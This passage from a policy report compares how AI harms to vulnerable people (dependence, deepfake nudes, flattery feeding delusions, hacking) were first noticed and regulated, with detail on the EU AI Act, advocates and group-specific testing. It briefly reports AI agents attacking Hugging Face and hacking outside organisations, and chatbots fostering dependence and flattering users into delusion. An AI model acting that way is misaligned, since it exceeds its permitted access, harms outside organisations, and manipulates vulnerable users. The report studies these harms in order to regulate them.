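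| Harm | First warning | First official act | First binding rule | Time from warning to act | Time from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | January 2022, academics | February 2023, Italy's data protection authority | November 2025, New York, all ages | 13 months | 46 months |
| AI-made sexual images | December 2017, a journalist | July 2019, Virginia's legislature | July 2019 for people who share images; December 2026 for AI systems, EU | 19 months | 19 months; 9 years for AI systems |
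| Flattery and delusions | August 2023, a psychiatrist | December 2025, state attorneys general | July 2026, China, in part | 28 months | 35 months |
| Hacking ability | March 2023, an AI developer and its testers | 2023, UK government testers | August 2025, EU duties for the most capable models | Under a year | 29 months |

The table counts Virginia's law as both an act and a rule and leaves out the New South Wales law because that law came before the warning.

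Academics, a journalist, a psychiatrist and a developer gave the first warnings in the four cases, and no children's agency or charity did. Academics were also among the first to warn of voice-cloning fraud. Sector regulators didn't give the first warnings either, though the psychiatrist's warning is some evidence that expertise in a particular field helps people notice new harms. The psychiatrist, Østergaard, recognised the danger because he knew the illness, but no health regulator was in a position to act on what he wrote.

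Capability testing did best, but on hacking, the harm it is best suited to detect. Before releasing a model, a developer can check in its own laboratory whether it can break into a test system. Dependence develops over months in real, lonely people, so nobody can observe it fully before release. Perhaps the most a developer can test is whether a model encourages it.

Concern for children produces rules faster than it produces warnings. The Belgian father's death in 2023 led to official statements of concern, whereas American legislators and the FTC acted after teenagers had died. Several of the resulting measures protect only minors, but adults benefit when legislators write the rule for everybody, as New York did with its suicide protocol in 2025.

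Agencies with broad existing powers could act soonest on harm that had already occurred. Italy's data protection authority needed 13 months and no new statute to act against Replika. But such an agency has to fit the harm to the law it enforces, so the case became largely about privacy notices and age checks. The €5 million fine did not make it unlawful to encourage a user's dependence.

### What would count against this pattern?

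Four cases can't prove a general rule, especially when all four are well known. The table can't include harms that nobody has noticed, so it gives no credit to an approach that would have caught them. The way a harm is defined can also change which approach comes first. If AI-made images of child sexual abuse were a separate case, child-protection bodies would probably come first or close to it. Thorn, a child-safety charity, published a warning with Stanford researchers in June 2023, and the Internet Watch Foundation's report followed four months later. That is a partial exception to the claim that population-based bodies notice harms late, and more like it would undermine the claim.

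A dangerous ability that tests missed and that first appeared in a real attack would be evidence against capability testing. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may be a partial example. Tests had already shown that models could hack, but knowing this did not prevent the attack.

Car safety may be the best counterexample in favor of sector regulators. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Two months later it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, after identifying 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. The regulator could see a pattern that no single driver or police force could, because the crashes were in its field and it could demand reports of them.

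## How can the three approaches be combined?

None of the three approaches would have caught all four of those harms early, which is a good reason to combine them. The EU AI Act is the fullest attempt so far. It sorts most AI systems by field of use, adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and protects vulnerable people in several articles.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

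Article 5(1)(b) of the Act prohibits AI that takes advantage of vulnerable people. Four conditions must all hold, according to the Dutch law firm Holla's *The AI Act explained*:

- a company sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system exploits a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation;
- this seriously distorts the person's behaviour, whether or not the company intended it;
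- the changed behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

If the three Californians lived in Dublin, the 14-year-old and the 78-year-old could both rely on their age. The 40-year-old man's unemployment might count as an economic situation, but his suicidal thoughts would count as a disability only if they came from a long-term impairment. Oxford University Press's *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* lists patients without disabilities, gamblers and people with addictions among the people the wording seems to leave out.

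Proving harm is probably the bigger obstacle. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that the "significant harm" test often excludes psychological harm. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on psychological health, so the difficulty may be more one of evidence. For example, a company could argue, perhaps correctly, that a widow who talks to its chatbot all night was already lonely.

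The ban might cover some fraud. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) gave the example of a deepfake that impersonates a family member, if it plausibly caused a significant loss. But the Commission decided that the ban did not cover tools for making sexual images, because they do not manipulate the victim into harmful behaviour. The EU therefore had to add its separate ban on nudification apps.

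### Vulnerability in the high-risk rules

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI without a new law. One of the criteria is whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position, for example because of their age, knowledge or social circumstances. This criterion is broader than the ban and closer to Luna's idea of layers, because it covers how much power the company using the system has over the person.

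However, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of eight existing areas, such as education, employment or law enforcement. Companionship isn't one of them, so a companion chatbot can't be added this way unless it fits one of the eight, however vulnerable its users are. A chatbot designed to recognise emotions may already be high-risk under another heading. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk, and the Commission chose to monitor them and AI companions instead. It does not have to review the eight areas until August 2028.

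Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". A company selling exam-marking software to schools would have to think about how the software treats younger pupils. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Neither article sets a standard that the system must meet for those groups.

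The July 2026 amendment kept the wording of these provisions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) but postponed the high-risk duties.

| Provision | What it does for vulnerable people | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Bans harmful exploitation of vulnerability | Applies since February 2025; authorities can enforce it since August 2026 |
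| Article 7 | Makes vulnerability a reason to add high-risk uses | The Commission's first review added none |
| Article 9 | Requires makers of high-risk AI to consider minors and other vulnerable groups | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Article 13 | Requires information on performance for particular groups, where appropriate | Same dates as Article 9 |

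### Has anyone enforced the ban?

There seems to be no public report of an authority enforcing the vulnerability ban. The first known test of the Act's enforcement, which Euronews reported in October, concerned AI agents that hacked outside organisations. When the Commission investigated Grok's sexual images in January 2026, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Four months is a short time, but dividing the work between the EU and national authorities may also slow enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest platforms, and national authorities handle most others. The AI Office would therefore deal with ChatGPT, while a national authority would deal with a small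 companion app running on another company's model.

Detection depends heavily on complaints. The AI Office's general complaint form requires people to identify themselves and give contact details, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains, and only insiders can report anonymously. A teenager who is embarrassed about her chatbot is unlikely to fill in the form. Small companies also face weaker penalties, because the lower of the two maximum fines applies to them, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For an app with a turnover of €2 million, the limit would be €140,000 (7 per cent of turnover) instead of €35 million.

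In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would add a layer of rules for children and is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that makers of companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. Unlike New York's law, the proposal would let a chatbot remember earlier conversations with a minor when safety requires it. Companies would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is a serious weakness because small firms can make companion apps too.

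### An office for one group inside a general regulator

A government can dedicate staff to protecting one group without setting up a separate agency. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it required the bureau to have an office for people aged 62 and over. The office does research, writes guides and works with other agencies. It has no enforcement power, so the bureau's lawyers bring any cases, usually under laws that protect customers of all ages.

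This arrangement avoids the miniature governments Haldane objected to, because the office can use the bureau's economists and investigators instead of hiring its own. Its best-known work is a 2019 study of the reports that banks send the government about suspicious payments. Reports involving older victims had quadrupled between 2013 and 2017, but in fewer than a third of them did the bank indicate that it had also told local, state or federal authorities. A general fraud team might never have looked for that gap. There seems to be no study of whether the office has reduced losses.

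The office depends on the regulator that houses it. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop almost all work. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, though litigation kept most of the dismissals from taking effect that year. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. Because the office exists by statute, only Congress can abolish it, but an administration can leave it with little to do. The Children's Bureau, by contrast, lost its programmes to rivals.

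An office like this also has no power outside its parent agency's field. If a chatbot persuaded the widow to send her savings to a stranger, the bureau could look at her bank's conduct, but it probably would have no authority over the chatbot's maker.

### An advocate without enforcement power

Norway appointed the first national ombudsman for children in 1981, and many countries now have a similar office. England's Children's Commissioner can demand information from public bodies and enter places where children live away from home, but cannot fine anyone. By demanding information from London's police, the commissioner showed in 2022 that they had strip-searched 650 children in three years. The Children's Bureau kept this kind of investigative work in 1946.

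The power does not extend to private companies, so a commissioner who wants a chatbot's safety records can only ask for them. Public argument may still work. In April 2025 the commissioner called for a ban on apps that make fake nude images of children, and a year later Parliament passed offences aimed at such tools. Other campaigners wanted the same thing, and the Grok scandal came in between, so it is unclear how much the commissioner's call contributed. The call also came more than seven years after a journalist first reported on deepfake pornography, so an advocate may be better at drawing attention to a harm than at finding it first.

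Ireland has given its children's advocate a role under AI law. The Ombudsman for Children, set up in 2004, investigates complaints about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals. It is also one of nine bodies that the government has named under Article 77 of the AI Act to protect fundamental rights. The Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation* explains that these bodies do not enforce the Act but can see documents that it requires companies to keep. If the documents are not enough, the bodies can ask the responsible authority to organise technical tests, according to William Fry's *Ireland designates nine authorities to safeguard fundamental rights*.

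These powers began in August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, whose makers do not yet have to keep the main documents. Since most companion chatbots aren't high-risk, the ombudsman may have little to inspect even after 2027. In April, the Ombudsman for Children's Office asked the Irish parliament to fix several other weaknesses (*General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, 2026). It wanted technical help, more money and a set deadline by which authorities must tell it about serious incidents. It also noted that the draft law mentioned children only in the name of the ombudsman's office.

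An advocate costs little compared with a regulator and creates hardly any new paperwork for companies. The main risk is that ministers and companies ignore it. An advocate that relies on the government for its budget may also become careful about what it criticises.

### Testing models for each group

Developers could run the same safety tests with simulated users who are children, older people or people in crisis, and publish a separate result for each group, because an average can hide a serious problem. For example, a chatbot might reply safely to 99 per cent of adults' risky messages but only 90 per cent of children's. If children sent 16 per cent of all risky messages, the overall score would be 97.6 per cent, even though children would get unsafe replies ten times as often as adults.

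The best evidence that such reporting works comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study found that all three companies released new versions within about seven months that cut the error for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not in the first study still misclassified 22 to 32 per cent of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that publishing results by group and naming the companies pushed them to improve.

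For chatbots, outsiders have done some of this work. BEUC's researchers created profiles of vulnerable users and tried them on three products:

- Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependence.
- Character.AI allowed deception and sexual content without protecting the user.
- Snapchat's My AI limited some features for young users but still raised concerns.

These were tests with invented users, so they do not measure how often real people come to harm.

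Some developers publish test results on how their models respond to users in crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Two months later Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages showing a clear risk, but in only 86 per cent of longer test conversations. Each company wrote and marked its own tests, so the two companies' scores can't be compared. The drop in longer conversations is still important, because the three Californians talk to the chatbot every night.

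Test results broken down by age are rarer. A few academic benchmarks test replies to younger children and teenagers separately, but there seems to be no established equivalent for older people. SB 1119's risk assessments should add some results for children, but elsewhere testing mostly depends on a developer's own decision, which nobody enforces. The situations that Xu and colleagues describe could be used as test cases for adults who belong to no listed group.

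Proper testing takes a lot of expert time. If a chatbot makes no mistakes in 300 independent test conversations, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 per cent. Testing three groups for ten kinds of harm at that level would take 9,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, experts would need 1,500 hours to grade them. A large developer can afford that, but it would be a heavy burden for a start-up. Testing can also fail if developers train their models to pass known tests or if simulated teenagers do not talk like real ones. A good score for children will not help the 14-year-old if the chatbot misclassifies her as an adult.

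### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who detects harm | What triggers a duty | Who enforces it | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers, authorities and people who complain | Field of use, model capability, or exploitation of a vulnerable person | AI Office and national authorities | Documents and tests for companies, specialist staff for governments | Popular products fall outside the heavier duties; authorities leave bans unused |
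| Office inside a regulator | Office staff, using the regulator's data | The regulator's ordinary rules; the person's age only directs the office's work | The parent regulator | A small team | The parent loses staff, money or interest |
| Independent advocate | The advocate, from complaints and research | A complaint or the advocate's own concern, which creates few duties for companies | Nobody, unless a regulator takes up the case | A small office | Others ignore it, or it can't get companies' records |
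| Tests reported by group | Developers or outside testers, before release | A legal duty or a voluntary promise | A regulator, if the law requires the tests | Expert time | Tests differ from real use, or companies choose easy ones |

The four designs can work together, since an office or advocate could choose which groups a developer must test for, and a regulator could then act on the results.

### Do layered rules only add cost?

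Companies object that each new layer of rules means more paperwork for the same product. The objection has some force in Europe. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that AI companions may fall under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law, although none of these was written for them. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the AI Act would raise the cost of an average high-risk system, priced at €170,000, by roughly €9,000 to €14,500, or about 5 to 9 per cent. Much of this cost is fixed, so it hurts small firms more.

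The EU has since admitted that the burden was "heavier than expected", but its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes this to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities, rather than to the number of layers. The regulation also lets the Commission lift a duty for certain products when sector law already protects people equally well, and the AI Act lets a company combine its risk checks with those it does under other EU laws.

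An extra layer of oversight is worthwhile when it covers people or harms that the others miss, as California's suicide protocol does. Sending the same incident report to a second office adds little. By this test, the AI Act's heaviest duties are poorly targeted. *Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) argues that concentrating on high-risk uses may leave products in the lower tiers under-regulated, and those tiers include most companion chatbots. The EU could therefore cut some of the paperwork for high-risk systems and still protect lonely users better.

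Cutting rules can also go wrong. IHREC, Ireland's human rights commission, warned that the changes to the AI Act were going ahead without adequate assessment of their effects. In February 2026 the children's rights network Eurochild (2026) and other groups complained that the draft changes did nothing to protect children from nudification tools. Legislators added a ban on these tools only later.
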